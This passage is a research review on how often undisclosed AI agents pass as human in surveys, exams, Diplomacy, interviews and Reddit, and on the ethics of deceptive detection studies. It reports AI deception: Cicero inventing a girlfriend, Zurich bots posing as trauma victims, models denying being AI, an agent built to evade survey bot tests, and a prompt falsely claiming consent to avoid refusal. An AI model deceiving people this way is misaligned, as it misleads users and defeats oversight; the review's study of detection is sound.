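The best public estimate comes from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They wrote a survey with 12 tests for AI agents and gave it to 893 apparent people on seven platforms. They also gave it to AI agents and, in person, to 211 people who were certainly human. This let them measure both a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, which few studies of deployed machines can do.

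Several of the tests were useless. More than 16% of the people tested in person failed some of them, so a researcher who relied on one of those would have mistaken many humans for machines. Five tests worked well. Some were based on how respondents typed, and others on the fact that an agent processes parts of a page that a human reader doesn't see. Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five, compared with 100% of commercial agents given simple instructions.

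The share of respondents who fail is not the share who are agents, because some humans fail too. If O is the share who fail, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, the base rate b follows from:

b = (O − F) / (H − F)

The table shows the results of this formula for the seven platforms. The third column shows the result if the tests catch every agent. The last column shows the result if they catch only two thirds, which is how often they caught one commercial agent when a person helped it.

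| Platform | Failed a test | Estimated agents, if tests catch all | Estimated agents, if tests catch two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 6.0% | 4% | 6% |
| Verasight | 8.6% | 6% | 10% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% | 9% | 13% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% | 10% | 15% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% | 12% | 19% |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6% | 18% | 27% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% | 40% | 60% |

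These estimates are probably too high for most platforms. People taking a survey at home can look up answers or paste in text, which they are unlikely to do in front of a research assistant, so the false-alarm rate online is likely to be above 2.4%. If it were 6%, the estimate for Prolific would be zero. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between Prolific and the 211 people tested in person. They also chose the five tests partly because those 211 people seldom failed them, which biases the 2.4% figure slightly downward.

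An agent could also be good enough to pass the tests. Independent experts built six agents without seeing the survey, and the tests caught all of them. A seventh agent, whose designer knew every test and could practise on the survey, was never caught. It took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for a human, and cost $6.23 to run, while the survey paid $1. At present prices, such an agent would lose money, but someone who wanted to change the result of a poll might be willing to pay for it.

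Machines that got into the sample changed one result. Mechanical Turk respondents rated using AI to complete surveys as considerably more ethical than people tested in person did, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once Zhang and colleagues removed everyone who had failed a test.

Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) found much lower numbers in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*. They recruited 5,200 respondents from 10 platforms and automatically checked the software environment in which each respondent took the survey. The check flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% on any other platform.

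In an earlier trial, the check caught all 125 surveys that AI agents had completed and flagged none of the 124 that humans had, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* But with only 124 people tested, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 3%, so the few flags on the other platforms could all be mistakes. Prolific built the check and paid for the study. Westwood declined an invitation to take part, and objects that outsiders cannot verify the results because Prolific has not let them use the check. The study also used participants with good records, who are presumably less likely than newcomers to be machines.

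Even the flagged responses on Mechanical Turk may not have come from LLMs. They showed poor comprehension and contradicted themselves, whereas the chatbots that Gordon and colleagues tested did better than humans on nearly every measure. The flagged responses more likely came from the simple scripts that have filled in surveys for many years. Amazon has since closed the platform (*Mechanical Turk is no longer available*, 2026), so the highest figures in both studies come from a platform where researchers can no longer recruit.

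The two studies roughly agree that agents seem to make up a few percent of Prolific respondents at most. This matters because much of the evidence on detection comes from Prolific. In the group chats with AI teammates, for instance, participants called 28% of their human teammates AI. If 4% of those "humans" had really been agents, and participants had recognised them as often as the known AI teammates, the false-alarm rate for real humans would still have been about 28%.

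### People who paste in AI answers

A survey respondent can be a real person who submits answers written by a machine, like the scam workers who copied replies from ChatGPT. Estimates of how common this is range from 1% to over 80%, largely because researchers count different things.

The most direct evidence comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). For this study, 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly donated their ChatGPT histories and their records of completed studies. Matching the times showed what each worker had asked ChatGPT during a study. ChatGPT had supplied all or part of an answer in 1% of submissions between December 2022 and February 2026 (7,100 of 712,930).

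Yet 68% of the workers had done this at least once. The top 5% of workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The share of people who have ever used AI in a study will therefore be many times higher than the share of submissions affected.

The 1% could be too low, since three quarters of the workers also used other chatbots, whose histories Sehgal and colleagues did not collect. It could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, because every worker in the sample was a regular ChatGPT user.

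Other researchers looked for signs of pasting in particular surveys. Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, recorded keystrokes from 928 Prolific participants in mid-2025. About 9% submitted text they could not have typed with the keys they pressed. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, found AI-assisted answers from under 10% of respondents on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk, in surveys with 250 respondents in total. They found no respondents who had handed the whole survey to an AI agent.

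| What researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|
| Prolific submissions with an answer from ChatGPT (Sehgal and colleagues) | 1% |
| Prolific participants whose keystrokes did not match their text (Asher and colleagues) | 9% |
| Prolific workers who said they had ever used AI on a study (Sehgal and colleagues) | 11% |
| Weekly ChatGPT users on Prolific who had ever used it on a study (Sehgal and colleagues) | 68% |

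Keystrokes are also ambiguous, because someone may paste in text from a website or an answer they wrote in another program. The 9% includes any kind of outside help.

### Whether researchers notice

On Prolific, researchers approve or reject each submission, and rejected workers go unpaid. In Sehgal and colleagues' records, researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions and 99.7% of the others. If a rejection counts as an accusation of AI use, the hit rate is about 0.4%, the false-alarm rate is about 0.3% and d′ is roughly 0.1. Researchers paid for all 60 of the assisted submissions to studies whose instructions expressly banned AI.

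Rejection rates are a poor measure of how often researchers suspect AI use, though. A researcher who suspects that an answer came from AI can pay for it and leave it out of the analysis, which avoids a dispute with someone who may be innocent. Many researchers probably also approve submissions in bulk before reading them. The records show that workers hardly ever lost money by using AI, but researchers may have noticed it more often than they rejected work for it.

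People can do better than this when asked to look for AI. In the 2024 study *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence*, participants told AI-written questionnaire answers from human ones with 76% accuracy. If they were equally good at recognising both kinds, their d′ was about 1.4. But if only 1% of answers were AI-written, about 3% of the answers they labelled as AI would actually be AI-written, so a researcher who rejected every suspicious answer would mostly reject honest participants.

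Researchers have raised alarms that they could not support. Van der Stigchel and colleagues reported in 2026 that bots might already have entered one of their own Prolific datasets, because the response times had an unusual pattern. Chetverikov (2026), in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, replied that odd response times do not imply bots. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, Van der Stigchel and colleagues accepted that their markers could not establish that bots were present, though they still consider such studies vulnerable.

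*The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an older scare over survey responses that looked automated. Litman, of the survey company CloudResearch, traced them to people abroad who spoke little English and took surveys for money. The responses were fraudulent because these people had lied about where they lived.

The platforms now rely less on people reading the answers. CloudResearch requires a government identity document and a matching selfie before someone can join its Connect panel, and it monitors mouse movements, typing rhythm and the device. These checks make it hard to create many false respondents. They are weaker against a real person who passes the identity check and then has an AI agent answer the questions, because the document proves only who owns the account.

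Prolific offers researchers a separate tool for detecting AI-assisted text, but it covers only open-ended questions. About half of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved choices, ratings or other fixed answers, which contain no prose to examine.

### A teaching assistant and 33 exam answers

Students may talk to the same teaching assistant for months. In spring 2016, Georgia Tech professor Ashok Goel used a program called Jill Watson to answer routine questions in the forum of an online course. At the end of term, he told the course's about 300 students that Jill was not a person.

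The course was about artificial intelligence, so these students had more reason than most people to suspect a machine. The Wall Street Journal reported at the time that one of them voiced a suspicion about Jill in the forum. The same student had earlier asked Goel whether he was a computer. These two incidents amount to one hit and one false alarm from one person, and they don't show what the other students thought.

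Peter Scarfe and colleagues at the University of Reading reported in 2024 that they had submitted 33 sets of GPT-4 answers to unsupervised psychology exams under the names of invented students. The markers, whose job includes looking for cheating, did not know about the test. They flagged two of the 33 submissions (6%), and the AI answers earned better marks on average than the real students' work.

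With so few submissions, the 95% interval for the hit rate runs from about 1% to 20%. The rate counts only flags, and a marker may hesitate to raise one because an accusation of misconduct can damage a student's career and is hard to prove from prose alone.

A false-alarm rate for the same markers would be hard to work out because some of the real students had probably used AI in the take-home exam. A flag on their work might be correct, and counting it as a false alarm would overstate the rate.

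### Cicero's opponents in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and make alliances that they usually break. In 2022 Meta entered an AI agent named Cicero in an online league without telling the other players. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues report in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that Cicero played 40 games between August and October, sent 5,277 messages and scored more than twice the human average. Meta says Cicero had 82 human opponents.

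Bakhtin and colleagues found no messages during the games indicating that a player thought Cicero was an AI. After one game, a single player mentioned a suspicion that one of Cicero's accounts might be a bot, but this had no further effect. One player in 82 is 1.2%, with a 95% interval that reaches about 7%. As on Reddit, this counts only stated suspicions, and players had little to gain from voicing one during a negotiation.

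The game also helped Cicero pass as human. Players mostly discuss where to move their armies, and they expect lies about those moves, so an odd or inconsistent message looks like treachery. Cicero could also invent details of a human life. *AI Deception* (2023) describes a game in which a player asked Cicero where it had been during an absence, and it answered with a lie that implied it had a girlfriend.

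Two years later, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested the same agent with people who knew to look for it. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* reports on about two dozen games between humans and Cicero in which the players marked the opponents they thought were AI. They identified Cicero reliably, though not perfectly. Its messages were more transactional than those of good human players, and it did less to build alliances.

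These two studies come closer than almost any others in the field to separating unprompted suspicion from prompted judgement, because both used the same machine and game. Cicero's style was presumably just as transactional in 2022, but only the later study asked players whether they were talking to a machine.

The comparison is confounded, however, because the later games had different players, some among the best in the world, and Cicero was famous by then. Some players may have read about its habits or tried to provoke them. It also won nearly every game, so a player could have identified it by its results rather than its messages. A better experiment would draw players from one pool, assign them at random to games with or without the question, and include some games with no machine.

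### Interviewers that disclose that they are AI

Companies and researchers who conceal a machine usually argue that people would refuse to deal with it or would answer differently if they knew. Some evidence supports them. Telling people at the start of the loan calls sharply cut sales, though disclosure had a much smaller effect on the Chinese truck drivers. An interview differs from both cases because the machine is collecting information, not selling anything.

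Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for real jobs to be interviewed by a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters then assessed the interviews and decided whom to hire. Applicants in the AI group were 12% more likely to receive an offer. More of them also started the job and stayed in it, and they were no less productive. In the transcripts, the AI's interviews were more consistent across applicants and gathered more information relevant to hiring, which may explain these results.

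If the 12% covers everyone assigned to the AI, it already accounts for any offers lost to refusals. For example, if 10% of applicants had refused to talk to a machine and received no offer, the remaining 90% would have needed an offer rate 24% above the human group's to produce the same result. In a 2025 version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel also describe a group of applicants who could choose their interviewer, and 78% chose the AI.

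The experiment had no group that talked to the AI without knowing it was one, so it didn't measure the effect of disclosure itself. An undisclosed agent might have done even better. But an employer whose disclosed AI interviewer gets better results than its human staff has little to gain from hiding the fact. Job applicants are unusually willing to cooperate because hanging up means losing the chance of a job.

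People who get a call from a pollster have no such reason to stay on the line. Marlar and Leon, in *Gallup Launches Research on AI Phone Interviewing*, describe pilot tests with more than half a million call attempts in seven languages on four continents. They write that a respondent could now complete a whole interview without knowing the interviewer was not human, unless told. Gallup has not published how many people refused, how many hung up after learning about the AI, or how many guessed before being told. It says only that many US respondents rated the experience positively, which leaves out everyone who declined.

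Marlar and Leon explain that in the United States, it may not be legal for an AI interviewer to dial numbers automatically or to obtain consent. If so, Gallup would have to call people who had agreed beforehand, or have a human begin the call and hand it over to the AI.

Hiding the AI could also make people's answers less candid. People tend to give human interviewers answers that make themselves look good, and they may be franker with a machine. Marlar and Leon point out that this benefit could disappear if the AI sounds convincingly human. A pollster that hid its AI might then keep more people on the line but get the same flattering answers as a human interviewer. Gallup could test this among people who had already consented to an AI interview by reminding a random half of them, just before the sensitive questions, that they were talking to a machine.

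## The ethics of deceiving people to measure detection

Gallup could remind its respondents that they are talking to an AI, but researchers studying whether people notice an unannounced machine can't, because a warning changes the result. The most realistic studies therefore deceive people, and this can harm them. Someone may grow fond of a partner who does not exist, or write a careful reply to an invented rape survivor.

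*Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) compares such research with medical challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately expose healthy volunteers to a disease, for example to test a vaccine. The medical rules require researchers to show that no other method would answer the question, and to protect third parties who might catch the disease from a volunteer. The comparison is less helpful on consent, because knowing about a machine changes whether a person notices it, whereas a volunteer's chance of catching a virus doesn't depend on knowing about it.

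### What the rules require

The main US rules are in the Common Rule, a federal policy on research with human subjects that dates from 1991, according to HHS's *Excerpts from the January 19, 2017 Revised Common Rule Preamble*. Researchers normally need informed consent, which means that people agree to take part after learning what the study involves. An institutional review board, the committee that checks an institution's research, can waive consent or let researchers withhold some information. Medical College of Wisconsin's *Waiver of Informed Consent Procedure* reproduces the pre-2018 text, which sets four conditions:

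- the research involves "no more than minimal risk to the subjects";
- the waiver "will not adversely affect the rights and welfare of the subjects";
- the research "could not practicably be carried out" without the waiver;
- subjects receive "additional pertinent information after participation", whenever appropriate.

The current version keeps these conditions and adds one about identifiable data. The words "whenever appropriate" allow a board to excuse researchers from debriefing. "Practicably" can also be interpreted in different ways, because asking for consent may make a study impossible either by spoiling the results or by leading people to refuse. A commenter on Retraction Watch's report about the Zurich experiment argued that expecting people to refuse is never an acceptable reason for not asking them.

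The American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017) allows psychologists to deceive participants only if the study's likely value justifies it and no effective method without deception is feasible. It forbids deceiving people about research expected to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. Psychologists must explain the deception as early as they can, at the latest when data collection ends, and let participants withdraw their data. The rule on recording voices also matters for studies of phone calls. Psychologists normally need consent before they record, but in a study with deception they can ask for it during debriefing, according to the extract in Defiance College's *Institutional Review Board Materials*.

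Companies usually fall outside the Common Rule, which covers research that federal agencies conduct or fund. A lender that tries an undisclosed bot on its own borrowers therefore generally doesn't need a review board's permission. The Atlantic's *The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen* (2025) reports that Facebook altered users' news feeds for one week in 2012 to see whether more or less positive content changed what they posted.

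In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025), the Coalition for Independent Technology Research says companies are probably running many more unethical experiments with generative AI, with even less oversight than scientists have. It complains that companies cite academic scandals to justify restricting outside researchers while running their own experiments on users. The coalition wants regulators to support transparency about digital experiments on the public, whoever runs them.

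### The safeguards of the texting study

Participants in Gressel and colleagues' week-long texting study knew they were taking part in research, agreed to let the researchers log their chats anonymously, and understood that they would not learn everything about the study in advance. The ethics board accepted that the risks were no greater than those of everyday online messaging, where people are often unsure who they are talking to. It also accepted that disclosing the AI would have invalidated the study and that no design without deception was feasible. The researchers would debrief participants immediately and delete their data on request.

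Gressel and colleagues screened volunteers for severe distress before the study. Software then scanned the messages for signs of anxiety, harassment or self-harm, and an assistant reviewed the chats twice a day. A moderate alert would have paused both of a participant's chats and led to a phone call the same day with an offer to withdraw. A severe alert would have ended the session and led to a referral to campus counselling. The staff rehearsed a severe case beforehand, but no distress events occurred.

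The researchers also limited the study to seven days to reduce the risk of emotional attachment, even though the agent's task was to create attachment. On the fourth day, its script called for a "sick day" with low energy and a reflective mood, to arouse sympathy. One participant described the agent's company as "almost addictive". Another wrote after the debriefing, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real."

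That sentence could express amazement as much as grief, and the same person had enjoyed the chats. If it did express grief, monitoring the chats for messages about anxiety or self-harm could not have caught it, because the loss came only when the person learned the truth, after the chats had ended. In the debriefing, Gressel and colleagues invited participants to contact them with any concerns, but they do not report checking on participants later.

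The safeguards barred links, but on the last day the agent sent a shortened web address for the app it was asking the participant to install. The app was harmless, so this exception probably added little risk.

### The dispute over the Zurich experiment

The Zurich team had no consent from the Reddit users its agents debated. An ethics committee at the University of Zurich had reviewed the plan in April 2024, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. The study was one of four in a project and the only one with AI bots, and the committee considered it "exceptionally challenging". The university told 404 Media that the committee had advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules, but that advice was not legally binding. The team could not have followed it on r/ChangeMyView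 without the moderators' permission, because the forum bans undisclosed AI content.

The researchers later changed the design without consulting the committee again. According to *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), the moderators' announcement to members, the committee had authorised "values based arguments", but the team switched to personalised and fine-tuned ones. The psychologists' code, which Lumen Learning reproduces in its course materials, requires research to follow "the approved research protocol". The prompt for guessing users' traits from their posts also falsely stated that the users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data, presumably so that the LLM would not refuse.

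The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but argued that the topic's importance made the study crucial. They wrote in posts quoted by Ho that "an unaware setting was necessary". In their view, experiments with consent cannot show how people behave when they don't know that someone is trying to persuade them, as they wouldn't with a real manipulator. They added that they had reviewed every comment for harm, and that the committee had acknowledged that prior consent was impractical.

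The review gave users only partial protection. Munger's *do not worry about ethical implications* quotes a plan that allowed researchers to check comments "before or shortly after" publication, so users might have read a comment before it was checked. The plan also told reviewers to look for both ethically problematic comments and comments that mentioned being written by AI. Munger suggests that the team may mainly have wanted to avoid getting caught.

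The moderators filed an ethics complaint with the university, objecting to the invented identities, the profiling and the unreviewed change to the study's design. They asked the university to advise against publication, review how the study had gained approval, apologise publicly and oversee such research more strictly. They also asked that future experiments that interact with users require moderators' permission.

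The chair of the ethics commission replied that the commission had investigated carefully, had formally warned the principal investigator, and would coordinate with communities before future experiments. But it had no legal power to stop publication, and the university thought stopping it would be disproportionate, because the project yielded "important insights" and the risks, including trauma, were "minimal".

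On 28 April 2025, two days after the moderators told members about the experiment, Reddit's chief legal officer wrote that it was wrong "on both a moral and legal level". He announced formal legal demands against the university and the team. That week, the university said the researchers had decided not to publish the results. The researchers offered users a "full and deeply felt apology". One researcher reported receiving dozens of death threats, according to The Atlantic.

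The university then told Swissinfo that responsibility lay with the researchers, because the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and had started the study only afterwards. That account is hard to reconcile with the formal warning unless the lead researcher and the principal investigator were different people. Zurich's data protection commissioner was concerned about the profiling but had not opened a formal investigation, because she first had to establish whether to investigate the university or individuals. No outcome of the university's internal investigation or of Reddit's demands appears to be public.

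The table compares the two studies on the main conditions.

| Condition | Texting study | Zurich experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Consent to take part | Yes, with some facts withheld | No |
| Minimal risk | Accepted by the ethics board | Claimed by the university, disputed by critics |
| No workable alternative | Accepted by the ethics board | Disputed |
| Debriefing | Individual and immediate | Public post by the moderators, over a month after the team contacted them |
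| Chance to withdraw data | Yes | None on record |

In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst applies nearly the same conditions to the Zurich study. She thinks the study probably did not qualify as low-risk research because the AI posed as a trauma therapist. She would have required a debriefing that let users opt out, and the moderators' permission, just as a researcher needs a school's permission to study its pupils. But she admits she might not have foreseen the invented therapist or abuse victim. An ethics committee cannot read an LLM agent's comments before approving it, so the committee would have to specify which claims the agent must never make.

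### Whether the knowledge was worth the harm

The case for the experiment is that hidden persuaders already exist and do not ask for consent. A small trial with human review can show how effective they are before they do serious damage. The agents wrote only a tiny share of the forum's comments. Another reader who commented on Retraction Watch's report argued that the trust they broke was misplaced anyway.

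There is also evidence that realistic settings matter. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 participants to different chatbots. Over eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each participant's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. It shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation. Studies of open persuasion could therefore badly overestimate what a hidden persuader achieves. Kalla measured this with recruited participants, not an unwitting online community, which weakens the claim that the Zurich team had no alternative. Kalla's participants were using a chatbot, though, so the study could not show how people respond to a machine they take for a person.

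The moderators argued that the experiment showed nothing new. OpenAI had recently tested how persuasive its models were on a downloaded copy of the forum's threads, without experimenting on anyone who had not consented. Christian Tarsney, a researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Atlantic that the main finding agreed with laboratory results. This criticism relies on hindsight, since nobody could have known that the results would agree without running a field experiment.

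The experiment's design is a more serious weakness. The moderators pointed out that the team had used several LLMs for different parts of the work, which made the findings harder to interpret. Dominique Sprumont, who heads a Swiss cantonal research ethics commission, called the scientific quality "more than dubious" and told Swissinfo that "bad science is bad ethics." The experiment also yielded little evidence on detection, and it could have run without the invented identities, since more than half of the comments in the released archive claimed no identity for their author.

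Critics disagree with the university about the harm. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, cited the members' reactions as evidence of it. MacGregor, the moderator who had noticed one of the bots, told Ho that he felt violated. A defender could reply that members were upset by the announcement rather than by the comments, and that those who never heard about the experiment were not harmed. But by that reasoning it would be kindest to deceive people and never tell them, even though they would still have had no say in the deception. Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at Oxford, accepts that high social value can sometimes justify deception, but says that consent underpins respect for persons.

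The deception also harmed people who never talked to the agents. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether members would still trust that they were not talking to bots. If members become more suspicious, a rape survivor who posts on the forum may have to prove that they are real. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research adds that the agents misrepresented the marginalised groups they impersonated.

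Whether to publish the results is a separate question, because the harm had already happened. The moderators argued that publishing would encourage other researchers to do the same, and that losing the paper was a reasonable penalty. Without publication, though, outside experts will probably never fully check the results.

Jaidka and Ahmed nevertheless analysed the released comments. In their ethics statement, they argue that ignoring such episodes does not reduce the risk, and that their work involved no contact with users. The deterrence argument also applies less to them, because they did not run the experiment and their paper does not reward the people who did.

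The archive has been treated as non-human posts without personal information, but an LLM wrote some of the comments using guesses about the person it was answering, and that person's post may still be online above the comment. Searching users' replies for accusations would reveal the most about detection, but it would require the users' own words. Using public posts can cause trouble even when researchers have ethics approval. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes a team that retracted a paper based on Reddit posts after complaints that it had distressed the community. A researcher who wants the full Zurich threads could reduce this risk by consulting the moderators first, publishing only counts, and leaving out any thread whose author objects.

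### Designs that deceive less

Researchers have several ways to reduce deception, but each one makes the results less realistic or less complete.

| Design | Who is still deceived | What the study gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Consent to possible deception | Volunteers who know they may be misled | Ordinary, unwarned behaviour |
| Closed platform | Volunteers only | Real stakes and existing relationships |
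| Agreement with moderators | Members, to a degree the moderators accept | Communities that refuse |
| Replay of archived threads | Nobody, or readers for a short time | The chance to question the partner |
| Random assignment in a service that already uses AI agents | Customers the company would have deceived anyway | Control over the agent and often direct evidence of suspicion |

When participants are asked to consent to possible deception, the wording can affect how much they suspect a machine. The consent form in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) warned participants that information in the study might not be accurate. That study did not conceal its AI, but a detection study could use a similarly general warning, such as that some details about other participants may be false. This would probably raise less suspicion than mentioning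 AI. Researchers could test this by giving each wording to a random half of the participants in all-human groups and comparing how many call a partner a machine.

Researchers could also leave time between the warning and the test. Volunteers might agree to let a researcher contact them under a false identity sometime in the next six months. By the time the researcher did, many would probably have stopped thinking about it. But people who sign up for such a study may be more trusting, or more interested in AI, than those who don't.

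A closed platform keeps outsiders from encountering the agents. The private Mastodon discussions worked this way, although some participants knew that bots were present. If participants have agreed to some deception, researchers don't have to announce the bots. But researchers cannot reproduce years of acquaintance or a stranger's request for money on such a platform.

Moderators can give researchers records of private reports against both AI and human accounts, which a secret experiment cannot provide. The moderators of r/ChangeMyView told Retraction Watch that they are happy to help researchers who approach them beforehand, though they would have refused the Zurich study. If the most protective communities always refuse, the results will come from other communities, which may be less watchful.

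Some researchers have tried partial disclosure in open communities. In *Towards Designing Social Interventions For Online Climate Change Denialism Discussions* (2025), the research accounts identified themselves as bots in their profiles but not in each post. The researchers concede that some members may not have realised the accounts were bots. Measuring detection with this design would mix two skills, because a member may recognise the bot from its writing or read its profile.

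*A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026) involved less disclosure. Two kinds of account gave awards to Reddit users. One introduced itself with "I'm a bot, beep boop", and the other posed as a long-time human fan, although the same automated procedure ran both. The researchers did not ask for consent. They planned to debrief users through a public post when the study appeared, because they thought users would not remember the award. Few recipients are likely to see such a post, so it would hardly meet Hurst's condition. But an unexpected award is far less likely to hurt anyone than an invented story of abuse.

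Replaying archived threads avoids exposing a live community to deception. Researchers could show volunteers old discussions that contain comments by both agents and humans, and ask for their general impressions before mentioning machines. This would give both a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. However, the volunteers cannot ask a question, request a video call or notice how a commenter responds to them. They also have no reason to care who wrote the comments.

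Any study that still deceives people should be large enough to justify the deception. If about 10% of people notice they are talking to a machine, researchers need roughly 385 people who talk to one to estimate that share to within 3 percentage points. With only 40, the 95% interval would run from about 3% to 24%, so the researchers would deceive people for a very rough estimate.

The order of the debriefing matters because hindsight bias can distort participants' memory of their first impressions. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), participants knew from the start that they were talking to a chatbot that mimicked human behaviour, but not which conversational strategies it used. The researchers revealed these strategies in stages during an interview so that they could record participants' original impressions first. A detection study could reveal the partner's identity in the same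 way, provided that participants learn the full truth within the same session.

Random assignment within an existing service can even reduce deception. Suppose a company already runs an AI support agent without telling customers that it is an AI. Researchers could persuade the company to tell a random half of them, and then ask both halves an open question about the conversation. The other half would be treated as before, so fewer customers would be deceived than without the study. The company could still refuse to publish an embarrassing result, so researchers would need a written agreement, signed before the first chat, that they can publish.

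## Whether ordinary users can serve as a check on AI systems

Results from such a company would help regulators and platforms decide how much they can rely on users to expose undisclosed machines. To expose one, a user has to notice something odd, confirm that the other party is a machine, and report it. Someone with the power to stop the operator then has to act on the report.

### Four steps from doubt to action

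The chance that a conversation leads to action is the product of four chances, each given that the previous step succeeded:

chance of action = notice × verify × report × act

Suppose an AI agent talks to 1,000 customers and 100 of them doubt that it is human. By the earlier estimate from the RealityTest results, about 12 of the 100 would get the agent to admit it is an AI by asking once. If 3 of those 12 report the agent and a regulator acts on one report in three, the regulator acts on one conversation in 1,000. A campaign that persuaded all 12 to report would raise this only to 4 in 1,000, and it would achieve nothing if the regulator never read the reports.

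If only one conversation in 1,000 leads to action, that may still be enough to stop a large operator, because the same agent talks to everybody. If the conversations are independent, the chance that at least one leads to action is 63% after 1,000 conversations and over 99% after 5,000. So users can raise the alarm even when the agent deceives nearly all of them. But their reports may come too late for people who have already sent money, and are hard to connect if a scammer opens a new account for each victim.

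In deployed settings, most users seem to miss that they are talking to an AI or keep their doubts to themselves, as members of r/ChangeMyView did during the Zurich experiment. Those who try to check may be falsely reassured, because models often deny being AI.

MacGregor, the Reddit user who recognised one of the Zurich bots, completed the first two steps but not the third. Some Ashley Madison customers did complain, but to the company that ran the bots, and a report is only useful if it reaches somebody independent of the operator.

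Forum moderators are independent, but they lack reliable tools to recognise AI-written text and rely on slow, inaccurate rules of thumb. False reports also take up moderators' time. Suppose members of r/ChangeMyView had reported 1% of the Zurich agents' comments and only 0.1% of human comments. With about 15 agent comments among 7,000 a day, moderators would have received about one correct report and 49 false ones a week.

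### Combining many weak judgements

A platform could try to make up for weak individual judges by combining many of them. If n people judge the same account independently and the platform averages their impressions, sensitivity grows with the square root of n:

combined d′ = d′ × √n

Averaging impressions across judges reduces random variation but leaves the average gap between machines and humans the same, so d′ grows with the square root of the number of judges. In the group chats with hidden AI teammates, d′ was 0.117. Raising it to 2, which corresponds to an 84% hit rate and a 16% false-alarm rate, would take (2 / 0.117)², or about 290 judges.

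That number is very uncertain. At the top of the 95% interval for d′ (0.257), about 60 judges would be enough. The bottom of the interval is just below zero, and if the true value is zero, no number of judges would do better than chance. If d′ is negative, a larger crowd is wrong more often. Jones and Bergen's judges had a d′ of about −0.87 against GPT-4.5 with its persona. Ten such judges, if independent, would have a combined d′ of −2.75 and would pick out the machine only about 3% of the time.

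Simple votes are less informative than graded impressions, so the platform would need roughly 500 of them at the group-chat rates. About 32% of judges would call a machine "AI" and 28% would call a human "AI", so a majority vote would classify every account as human. The platform would have to set its threshold at about 30% instead, which requires knowing how often people call real humans "AI" in that setting.

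The larger problem is independence, because people often rely on the same weak cues, as participants did in the group chats that Yan and colleagues ran. A person who types quickly may seem machine-like to all 290 judges, and averaging doesn't remove an error that everybody makes. If ρ is the correlation between two judges' errors about the same account, the formula becomes:

combined d′ = d′ × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

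The combined d′ can't exceed d′ / √ρ, however many judges take part. The table shows the combined d′ for judges who each have a d′ of 0.117.

| Judges | Independent errors | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 1.17 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| 292 | 2.00 | 1.01 | 0.36 |
| No limit | No limit | 1.17 | 0.37 |

Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to detect in an experiment, makes a d′ of 2 unattainable. The group chats could provide a rough estimate of the real correlation, because in groups of two humans and one agent, both humans judged the same agent.

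### A crowd with known answers

Some evidence suggests that real crowds do better than their individual members, although it concerns pictures and videos. In *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, Elmas (2026) studied r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum whose members discuss whether something is real or AI-generated. In some posts, the submitter already knows the answer and sends it privately to the forum's bot. After 12 hours, the bot publishes a score for the community's overall opinion and reveals the answer.

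The community correctly judged 72.3% of 285 such posts. It recognised 95 of 119 AI-generated items and wrongly flagged 55 of 166 real ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.3. Individual commenters who explained their verdicts were right 66% of the time, with a d′ of about 0.9.

The crowd did better than its individual members, but by less than its size would suggest. If commenters' errors were independent, two commenters together would do as well as the whole community, and ten would reach a d′ of 2.8. Threads on the forum average 36 comments, counting replies. Commenters can read earlier comments before replying, so they may repeat one another's mistakes. They also mostly use the same kind of evidence, since 70% of the explanations named a visible or audible detail such as an odd hand.

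A crowd can also succeed without averaging its members' judgments if one member finds decisive evidence. Only 3.9% of individual explanations cited a search for the item's source, while 20.6% of the bot's summaries of whole threads did. Elmas suggests that a single reverse image search can settle a discussion. The comparison probably exaggerates this effect, because a thread has many more chances than a single comment to include a search. The idea is plausible but less useful for conversations, because a message that an LLM has just written has no original to find, though a dater can still search for a match's profile photo.

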